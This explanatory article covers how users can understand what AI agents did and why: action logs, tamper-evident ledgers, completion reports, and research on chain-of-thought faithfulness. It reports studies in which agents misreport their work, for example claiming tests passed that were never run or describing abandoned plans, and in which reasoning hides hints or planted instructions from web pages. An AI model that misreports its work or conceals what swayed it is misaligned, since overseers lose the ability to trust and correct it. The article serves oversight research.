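# Making an AI agent's actions legible to its users

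## What OpenAI's 2023 paper asked for

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can search for flights, compare them and book one, possibly while its user is busy with something else. The user then needs a way to find out what the agent did and why. Legibility is how well users can understand this. It depends on the record of the agent's actions, the explanation of its reasoning, and the reader, who may be short of time or lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake.

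*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues wrote for OpenAI in December 2023, gives an early account of what legibility requires. Legibility is one of seven practices it describes. The others are testing whether an agent suits its task, restricting its actions and requiring human approval for some of them, giving it cautious default behaviour, monitoring it automatically with a second AI system, making it traceable to a responsible person, and keeping the ability to shut it down. Shavit and colleagues offered the seven as a starting point for a set of baseline practices, which would make it possible to say who had failed to take reasonable care when an agent causes harm. They did not present the practices as finished rules, and they listed open questions about each.

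### How an agent works

Agents differ from other AI systems by degree. Shavit and colleagues measure a system's "agenticness" by how far it can adapt and "achieve complex goals in complex environments" without much direct supervision. A system is more agentic if it can handle harder and more varied goals, cope with more complicated surroundings, adjust to unforeseen events, and work reliably with less human help. Legibility is a problem only because agents work with less human help, since a user who directed every step would not need a report.

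Most current agents are built around a language model, which on its own can only generate text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the computer it is running on. The model may generate some intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it writes either a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to act, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking a button. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user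 instead of a tool call. A single request from the user can set off hundreds of calls.

In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model's first response contains some reasoning and a command to print the file. The harness runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model. Eventually the model finishes with the message "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

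A run of this kind can produce an action log, a chain of thought and a completion report. The action log is the list of tool calls and results that the harness recorded, and the completion report is the closing message about what the agent did. The harness executes the tool calls, so it can record each one as it happens. The model generates the chain of thought and the completion report, and no step in the loop that Bolin describes compares either of them with the log. The trace of the run is whatever mixture of these an interface displays, together with any plans, summaries and screenshots.

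Three parties contribute to the trace. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds and runs the system around the model and provides the user interface. The user starts the agent and sets its goal. One organisation can have more than one role. If a software company builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and tools, OpenAI is the developer and shares the role of deployer with the software company, while the customer who wants a meeting is the user. Legibility is mostly the deployer's responsibility because the deployer controls the interface, but it can only display the information it receives. In Codex, for example, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus encrypted content for OpenAI's servers to decrypt.

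### What users should be able to see

Shavit and colleagues argue that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice problems and step in, during the run or afterwards. They therefore want users to see the agent's chain of thought, which can expose errors (including the pursuit of the wrong goal) and helps with later debugging. They add that it "instills trust when deserved". The qualification matters because an explanation that raised trust in good and bad work alike would leave the user worse off than no explanation.

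*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* also suggests that deployers show users everything that passes between the agent and its surroundings, including tool results and messages from other agents. Part of the reason is security. An agent reads web pages, emails and other agents' messages as it works, and an attacker can plant instructions in them. A user who sees only the agent's own words may be unable to tell that the agent followed an attacker's instruction.

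Shavit and colleagues also propose a ledger, a version of the action log for the user to read. The agent does not have to stop and wait for approval, so a ledger can cover far more actions than a person could approve one at a time. The ledger would show the agent's reasoning next to the entries, since a list of actions alone can be hard to interpret.

An example from the white paper's introduction shows what each of these contributes, although it is used there to show how several parties can share the blame for a harm that any of them could have prevented. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

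If the deployer had provided a ledger, it might have listed a search for recipes, a search for flights and a payment to an airline, with the time and the amount. Anyone who glanced at it would see that a shopping errand had led to a flight booking, but not why. The chain of thought might show the reason if the model had taken "Japanese cheesecake" to mean a cake whose ingredients are sold only in Japan. The exchanges with tools might show a different cause, such as a hidden instruction on a recipe page to book the flight. A user whose request the model misread can word it more carefully next time, but that would not help against a hostile web page. In that case, it makes sense to stop the agent and check what else it did after reading the page.

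The example also shows a limit of ledgers, since even a perfect entry for the plane ticket doesn't help once the refund period is over. Shavit and colleagues therefore hold that actions users can only review afterward should be easier to reverse than actions that require approval. An agent could order cream cheese without asking, because the user can cancel the order or at worst ends up with extra cream cheese, but it would need the user's consent to buy an airline ticket. Whether an action can be reversed also depends partly on how often the user checks the ledger. If a ticket has a 24-hour refund period, a user who checks every evening can still return it, but one who checks only on Sundays will usually be too late. The white paper doesn't address this timing, so a deployer who applied the principle would have to assume how often users check.

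### The difficulties

Shavit and colleagues call the chain of thought a "convenient source of truth" about how an agent settled on an action, but they warn that users cannot yet fully rely on it because it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what actually produced the answer or action. Early experiments had found that models sometimes do not use their written reasoning to reach their answers, so a user who reads a sensible chain of thought may feel safe without good reason. As an alternative, the paper mentions showing users data from probes, which measure a model's internal activity, but it describes such methods as nascent. A ledger avoids this problem because a payment recorded by the harness took place whatever the model's reasoning was.

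Both the ledger and the reasoning can become too long to follow. In 2023, agents were already producing thousands of words per action, and researchers were building more elaborate schemes such as "Trees of Thought", in which a model explores several branching lines of reasoning before picking one. Shavit and colleagues expected this material to become more than a user could feasibly follow. They tentatively suggested having another AI system read it, which belongs to the separate practice of automatic monitoring and raises the question of whether the monitor is reliable.

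An image can contain a message that affects a model but that a human viewer cannot detect. Showing the user the agent's full trace does not help much in this case, because the trace could include the image that misled the agent and the user would see nothing wrong with it.

The white paper also discusses future systems that reason in some compressed form. Such systems might perform better, but people might be unable to read their reasoning at all. Better displays could not fix this problem, unlike the others. Developers would have to choose between performance and readable reasoning, and those who chose readable reasoning could lose ground to competitors who did not.

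Shavit and colleagues reject the idea that a user could get around these problems by asking the agent afterwards why it acted as it did. They warn that the answer is likely to be a confabulation, a plausible justification with no real connection to the original cause. The warning is reasonable, but the support they cite for it is thin. It is a 2020 formal analysis of explanation and lying by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, not an experiment on the kind of model that drives today's agents. If the warning is right, it also applies to completion reports, since the model writes those after the event too. A reader can check a report of what the agent did against the log, but has no comparable record for checking the agent's stated reasons.

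### The open questions and the grants

The discussion of legibility ends with six questions, which in plainer words are these:

1. Should deployers have to show users their agents' internal reasoning?
2. Should all reasoning by agents, including communication between agents, have to be in natural language, so that people can audit it more easily later?
3. How can developers and deployers produce accounts of an agent's reasoning that are more faithful to the logic the system really used?
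4. How can developers make their models reason in ways that users or deployers find easier to understand?
5. How should deployers design the user's experience so that people can easily understand an agent's reasoning and act on it?
6. How can users easily pick out, from among an agent's many actions, the ones most likely to be mistaken or ill-informed?

Only the last of these is about actions. The other five concern reasoning, and none covers what a ledger should contain, how detailed it should be, who should keep it, or for how long. Shavit and colleagues seem to have considered the record of actions easier to handle than reasoning.

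The questions also depend on one another more than the list suggests. A duty to show an agent's reasoning would help users little if the reasoning were unfaithful, and a rule that agents must reason in natural language would not make it faithful. Even if the reasoning were faithful and in plain English, users would have hundreds of entries to read and no idea where to start.

OpenAI offered grants for research on these questions through *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023), a programme that opened on 14 December 2023, with applications due on 20 January 2024. The grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000 for projects of three to eight months. Anyone could apply, though OpenAI particularly welcomed academic, non-profit and independent researchers and ruled out commercial products. It favoured work that could influence the development of agents soon, for example within twelve months. On legibility,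 OpenAI asked how to design agents so that people can see their internal reasoning and communication, how to ensure that "this presented reasoning is faithful to the logic the agent truly employed", and how users can identify mistakes. This shorter list omits the paper's questions about what deployers should have to do, which are matters of policy more than of engineering. The programme's page lists no recipients.

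Both the white paper and the grant call use "legibility" for two properties, and a record of an agent's actions can have one without the other. The first is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what the agent did and decided. The second is legibility in the stricter sense, which means that people can understand it. An engineer might be able to reconstruct the cheesecake errand exactly from a log of four hundred raw tool calls, but the person who wanted the cake might not understand any of it. A short, clear summary might be easy for that person to follow and still omit the plane ticket. The European Union's AI Act handles the two properties separately. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

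## Records of what an agent did

An auditor reconstructing a run starts with the action log, and what they can learn from it depends on what the harness writes in each entry. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its log field by field. When the model requests a tool call, the harness decides whether to allow it, sometimes by asking the user, and logs the decision. If the call goes ahead, the harness writes another entry when the tool finishes. Both entries include an identifier for the call and another for the user's prompt, so an auditor can find every entry that followed from one prompt.

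The decision entry gives the time, the tool, whether the harness accepted or rejected the call, and where the decision came from. A one-time "yes" from the user is recorded differently from a "yes, and don't ask again", a refusal or an automatic decision. But the automatic category combines saved rules, company policy, tools that Claude Code treats as safe, and a classifier that screens calls on the user's behalf. If a user chose "don't ask again", later calls of that kind also count as automatic. When a rule refuses a call, the entry doesn't record which rule it was.

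The result entry gives the time, the tool, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the size of the input and the result. By default it leaves out the arguments, such as a command's text or a file's path. A setting adds them, but the harness cuts any value longer than 512 characters. Recording what a tool returned requires a further setting and a tracing feature still in beta. That record omits images, PDFs and calls that ended in an error.

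These defaults protect private information, but they can make the log nearly useless as a ledger. Suppose the agent in the cheesecake errand had paid the airline through a connector the user had installed. Claude Code's default decision entry for such a connector gives the tool's name only as "mcp_tool", so the log would show that the harness allowed a call at a certain time, but not the airline or the price.

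### A shared format

If each company chose its own log fields, different companies' agents would produce incompatible logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the operating records of software, is trying to prevent this. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. A span can be nested inside the span of the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one for a call to an agent.

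| Information | Claude Code's exported log | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Included | Start and end of each span |
| Tool | Included, but hidden for some connectors | Recommended |
| Arguments | Off by default | Off by default |
| Result | Success and size included, content off by default | Error type if the call failed, content off by default |
| Approval | Decision and its source | No field in the tool span |
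| Sub-agent | Identifier, in recent versions | Name and identifier, in the agent span |

The missing approval field matters because an auditor usually wants to know whether a person agreed to an action. Companies fill the gap in their own ways. For instance, OpenAI's Codex writes separate events for the decision about a tool call and for its result (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). The conventions are also unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

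### Who keeps the log, and who sees it

The harness writes the log, but whoever controls where the log is stored keeps it. Claude Code exports nothing to an outside system until someone turns the export on. A developer can do this individually, or a company can do it for all its staff and prevent them from changing where the records go. Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session, but Anthropic warns that the transcript format changes between versions, so software that reads it may stop working after an update.

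Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, gives the organisation more control over records than it gives the user. An administrator sets up log exports, which Anthropic offers only on its Team and Enterprise plans. Current versions export no prompts, responses or tool arguments unless the organisation asks for them. Enterprise customers can also retrieve full session transcripts on request. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes an approval field that a non-specialist can understand. It shows whether the user approved an action, the user rejected it, or it went ahead automatically under existing permissions.

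Shavit and colleagues wanted a ledger for the user. The structured logs in these products mostly serve administrators and engineers, while ordinary users rely on what the interface displays. Anthropic has been improving that display in Claude Code. In November, it announced in the release notes that users can reopen finished sub-agents (helper agents that a main agent starts for parts of a job) from a list of the session's tasks (Anthropic, 2026). A change from late October stops users from approving a recently blocked call they cannot read in full, for instance because the terminal window is too short.

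*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of what products display, examined 30 widely used agents. It found that 10 provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning, and another 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the business products, public information did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs. Staufer and colleagues worked from public material up to 31 December 2025 and ran no tests, although they tried out interfaces where they could and invited the companies to send corrections. Their figures therefore describe what companies documented, so an agent with a good but undocumented trace would have scored badly. They also did not check whether the documented traces were complete.

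The EU's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must meet the logging requirement in Article 12 and, under Article 13, make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Deployers must give the explanations required by Article 86. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, to as late as December 2027 for systems like those that screen job applicants.

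An agent that only writes code or runs shopping errands would normally fall outside these duties. The Act also requires the logs to be kept for at least six months. But Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that its logging rules assume a company is in charge of the log. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer is the provider, deployer and overseer at once.

### Where logs fail

A log entry records what a tool returned, which may differ from what happened. Suppose an agent pays for a train ticket and the payment service charges the card but takes too long to reply. The harness records an error, the model tries again, and the second call succeeds. The log now shows one failed payment and one successful one, but the user's bank statement shows two charges. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that the companies behind the tools should keep logs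 too, since these may give a better view of a tool's effects. Here, comparing the agent's log with the payment service's log would reveal the double charge.

A single entry can also cover many actions. If the agent runs a script that deletes forty files, the harness records one command. Claude Code does not pass its export settings to the programs it starts, so even a program that can produce its own OpenTelemetry records needs separate configuration.

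Sub-agents create another gap. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A harness can at least keep track of the sub-agents it starts. Anthropic explains that when Claude Code's tracing feature is on, a sub-agent's calls appear nested under the call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation forms one trace. Recent versions also put an identifier for the sub-agent in ordinary log entries. Entries from the main agent lack this identifier, and so do entries from "teammates", which are agents that run alongside the main one in the same process, so the field can't be used to tell a teammate from the main agent. If an agent delegates work to another company's agent over the internet, the user's harness can record only the request and the reply.

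The person instructing the agent can be just as hard to identify. When Claude works in a shared Slack channel, it acts under the organisation's identity, and Anthropic advises administrators not to rely on the log's user fields to work out who asked for something.

Even a complete log is weak evidence if its keeper could have edited it. A company whose agent caused a loss might have a reason to delete an entry, and so might an employee who approved the action. Zhang proposes PunkGo, a system that sits between the agent and the computer and keeps a log in which such changes are detectable. PunkGo computes a hash of every entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes with almost any change to the data. It then pairs the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single top hash remains. Public logs of website security certificates already use this structure, called a Merkle tree.

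Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can check that nobody has since altered the entries it covers. Proving that one entry belongs to the log requires only the neighbouring hashes on the way to the top. A log of 10,000 entries needs 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes, which matches the size Zhang reports. The median delay is small, at under 1.3 milliseconds per action.

The design protects the log against the agent, but not against the computer's owner. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrator access could stop PunkGo, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. An outsider who held an earlier top hash would notice, but PunkGo does not yet have a way to share hashes with outsiders. A tamper-evident log also preserves errors, so the misleading entry about the failed train payment would remain exactly as the harness wrote it.

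### The completion report

Most users will read the model's completion report before they open the harness's log, but the two may not match. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two across 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, 83% of them from Claude Code.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to split each report into separate claims, such as "edited the settings file" or "all tests pass". They then matched each claim to at most one entry in the log. When a claim named a file or command, a simple text search could find the entry, and a language model handled claims that the rules could not place. Their measure of omission is the share of the log that no claim matched:

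Om = 1 − (log entries matched by a claim ÷ all log entries)

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in an invoicing program with 22 calls. It reads 11 files, runs 6 searches, makes 1 edit, runs the tests 3 times and deletes 1 old folder. It reports, "I fixed the date error and the tests pass." The two claims match the edit and one test run, so omission is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. Most of the omitted calls are routine, and a good summary would leave them out. The user would probably want to know about the deleted folder, but omission would still be 0.91 if the agent had run another search instead of deleting it.

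Omission averaged 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, so reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this is because the reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions cannot score below 0.93, however informative it is. Even a claim like "updated all twelve test files" would count as one action. Omission therefore measures how much reports compress, but not whether they leave out what matters. Measuring it only for consequential actions would be more informative. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 calls that matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting folders, but they don't report omission separately for those calls.

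They also tested how much of the log another language model could recover from the report alone. The model listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the list contains wrong items or misses real ones. The average was 0.20. In the invoicing example, a reader would list one edit and one command. Both are right, but 20 of the 22 actions are missing, so the score is 0.17. This measure also penalises short reports, and it does not measure what a human developer would have understood.

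According to the paper's abstract, neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work. In the detailed results, omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but that difference is too small to help anyone spot a bad session from its report.

#### Drift towards the plan

Agents often announce a plan before they start, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether agents' reports describe the plan or the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. Drift is the share of the report's sequence that fits, in order, within the plan, minus the share that fits within the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports an edit and a test run. The whole report fits the plan and half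 of it fits the log, so the drift is 0.5.

Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Drift measures how much more a report resembles the plan than the work. Its median was zero across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose as the work departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55, and in the sessions that departed furthest, reports tended to be closer to the plan than to the work.

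Part of this pattern comes from how drift is measured. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, anything in the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift cannot be above zero. The further the work departs from the plan, the higher drift can be, but the definitions don't force it to rise. The result is therefore still some evidence that reports lean towards abandoned plans, though the correlation probably overstates this.

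#### False claims

For a user, a false claim is usually worse than an omission, but the study's evidence is weakest on false claims. Its language model judged that 35% of claims had no support in the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked the model by coding 99 claims by hand, and agreed with it only 56% of the time. The model was much more lenient, finding support for 67% of these claims, compared with their 36%. They therefore draw no conclusion about how common false claims are.

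The claims coded by hand still show what a false report can look like. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), but the log contained no command that would have created one. A reader could have caught both by checking the log. Even here, though, a claim may lack support only because the log is incomplete, for example if a sub-agent's calls are missing.

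Tang and colleagues studied misreported progress in a larger set of 20,574 real coding sessions. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's summary, Tang's team identified seven recurring kinds of conflict between agents and developers, including one over how agents report progress. Most episodes took extra effort from developers and reduced their trust but did no damage, and most of the visible fixes required the user to correct the agent explicitly.

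Another approach is to write the user's report from the log. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks the user's goal into separate requirements and follows each one through the run. It marks a requirement as satisfied only if it can cite a supporting passage in the log. If a user asks for a refundable hotel room and the agent books one without any tool result about refunds, the system should flag the mismatch. A language model then turns these findings into a short, plain-language account. In tests on two benchmarks and three types of agent, human and AI judges rated these accounts as more faithful and complete than those from a language model given only the log and a request to explain it. The system does not judge whether the agent's final answer is correct, and it depends on the log containing the arguments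 and results that many exports leave out by default.

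## Explanations of why an agent acted

A log does not show why an agent acted, so users who want to know depend mostly on text the model wrote. The chain of thought is the most promising source, because the model writes it before it acts.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token with a single pass of calculation over everything it has received and written so far, then adds the token to the text and begins the next pass. Written reasoning helps because one pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. A model multiplying 47 by 86 can write down that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, and later passes can add the two numbers.

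But anything the model can work out within a single forward pass can affect its answer without appearing in its written reasoning. If a travel site labels one hotel "best value", an agent might choose that hotel because of the label while its reasoning discusses only location and price. Training does not necessarily correct this. Young (2026) points out in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that rewards based only on the final answer give the model no direct incentive to keep its reasoning faithful.

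A user may see the raw reasoning, a summary of it, or a justification that the model gives afterwards. Only the raw reasoning existed before the action, so only it could have helped to cause the action. A summary can leave out the reason that mattered, and a later justification may be the kind of confabulation that Shavit and colleagues warned about. Even raw reasoning can include steps that rationalise an answer the model had already settled on, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls "post-hoc reasoning".

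### The hint test

Researchers cannot yet read a model's internal calculations as a line of reasoning, so they cannot simply compare the calculations with the text. Instead, they plant a cause and check whether the text mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The test has four steps:

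1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a faithfulness rate:

Faithfulness rate = switched cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched cases

Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Mars, and the model correctly answers carbon dioxide. The second prompt adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is argon. The model now chooses argon and gives a plausible reason, that argon does not react with anything and so builds up over time. This counts as unfaithful because the professor's opinion was the only difference between the prompts, and the model's reasoning never mentions it. If the model switched to the professor's answer on 40 questions out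 of 100 and acknowledged the professor in 30 of them, its faithfulness rate would be 75%. The other 60 questions do not count, because the hint had no visible effect.

For an agent's user, the professor stands in for anything the agent reads that might sway it, such as a hidden instruction on a recipe page.

The method goes back to 2023, when, by Young's account, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert shifted models' answers but went unmentioned in their explanations. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25%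 of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

Young's 2026 rates were higher, at 69.7% overall, but ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests three reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

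The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of model. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, measured faithfulness was 53.9% with the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint. It was 97.3% with a second method, which accepted any mention of the professor and sent only unclear cases to other AI judges. If a model writes "the professor says argon, but let me work it out" and then argues its way to argon, it has mentioned the hint without acknowledging its influence, so the reader doesn't learn that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

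How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its supposed source. They acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Written reasoning may therefore expose obvious rule-breaking more often than ordinary bias.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both to whether one river is longer than another and to the reverse question, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

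### What the final answer leaves out

Many users see only the final answer, which can be less informative than the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models chose the wrong option that a hint suggested. He searched the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint. These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

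| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (AI judge) | Hint appears in the reasoning but not the answer (word search) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 23.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 19.6% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 36.9% |
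| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 58.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 32.6% |

The four models with the most faithful reasoning almost never mentioned the hint in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in none of its 819 answers.

A word search misses paraphrases, and words on the list such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons, especially in long reasoning. The prompts also asked the models to select one option, and a short answer to such a request has little room for reasons. The omissions therefore do not prove concealment, and Young hypothesizes that they are a by-product of training. Still, a user who saw only the answers would have missed most of the hints.

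### Whether harder tasks make reasoning more faithful

A model can copy an answer from a professor without written reasoning, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the text. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses this point to respond to the hint tests, arguing that reasoning should be most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

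To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B maths questions that were too hard for them, along with a clue to each answer. The models had to supply a whole number, because in a multiple-choice test a model can pick the hinted option by luck. Some of the 131 clues took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

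METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step from the clue to the answer. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed this test.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint test. In METR's example, a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model does the calculation but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. The reasoning passes despite misstating where the numbers came from. The source can be what matters most to an agent's user, because it shows whether the agent misread a request or was influenced by a hostile web page. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also acknowledges that the unusual prompt it used to make models rely on the clues could have made them mention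 the clues more often.

METR's other result is more encouraging, because it shows that a model's reasoning can reveal a problem even when it omits the cause. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the question and the model's reasoning and answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used one. As a detector, o3 caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without them. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the models often failed to mention them.

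Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested METR's premise differently. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one written step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For example, they might change the 36 in "3 boxes of 12 eggs is 36 eggs" to 75. If the model still reached the right answer, it was not depending on that step.

On Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on academic multiple-choice questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Part of the gap comes from faulty scoring, as the rates were 0%, 15% and 24% in a random sample labelled by hand. But the rates still rose in the same order, and altered numbers alone led to wrong answers 16 times as often on difficult arithmetic as on the school problems.

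These results support METR's premise that models rely more on their written steps when a task is hard for them. They don't show that the steps are a faithful account, because Jia and Mu measured only whether the text affects the answer. A model can depend on every step it writes and still omit the hint that led it to those steps. Their main models were also small. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning followed altered steps much less often, and how often it followed them did not rise steadily with difficulty.

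*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using probes, which read information from a model's internal activity. On easy recall questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, it cut the text by at most 30%, which suggests that more of the writing helped the model reach its answer. The models also backtracked almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift, so an "aha" in the text usually reflected a real change inside the model.

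Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. A problem that one model can solve only by writing out its reasoning may be easy for its successor, whose written reasoning about it might then be less informative.

### Readable reasoning and the steps that matter

Reasoning that affects the answer is of little use to someone who can't follow it. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility here means whether the user can read and follow the text, a narrower sense than the one used so far. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, scored between 97% and 100% of the maximum on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage.

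The scores cover only hard problems that the models answered correctly. Emmons and colleagues do not present the scores as a measure of faithfulness. A text can explain how to reach an answer without showing how the model reached it.

Nor does readable text reveal which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in the maths reasoning of small Qwen3 models. They had the model continue 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

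Importance of a step = share reaching the original answer with the step − share without it

In one geometry solution, two remarks began "Alternatively, maybe" and suggested a possible error. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best scored about a ninth of what was attainable. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when it was right.

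The judges were AI models, so the study doesn't show how well people would do. The measure also gives a score close to zero to any step the model would almost always write, even when the solution depends on that step. Still, the result suggests that someone who skims a long trace for the turning point may pick a sentence that looks decisive but had no effect.

Users also need to judge individual explanations, and average rates don't help much with that. Shen and colleagues had two experts label more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four models. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful in 23% of cases where the answer was correct and 52% of cases where it was wrong. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence of faithful reasoning. The experts relied on visible signs such as skipped steps, so they would miss unfaithful reasoning that reads smoothly.

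### From short questions to agent runs

All these experiments used short questions with known answers, and their rates do not apply to agents. A faithfulness rate of 75% covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer. The experiments do not measure how often similar influences change what an agent does, so a user cannot conclude that a quarter of an agent's explanations are false.

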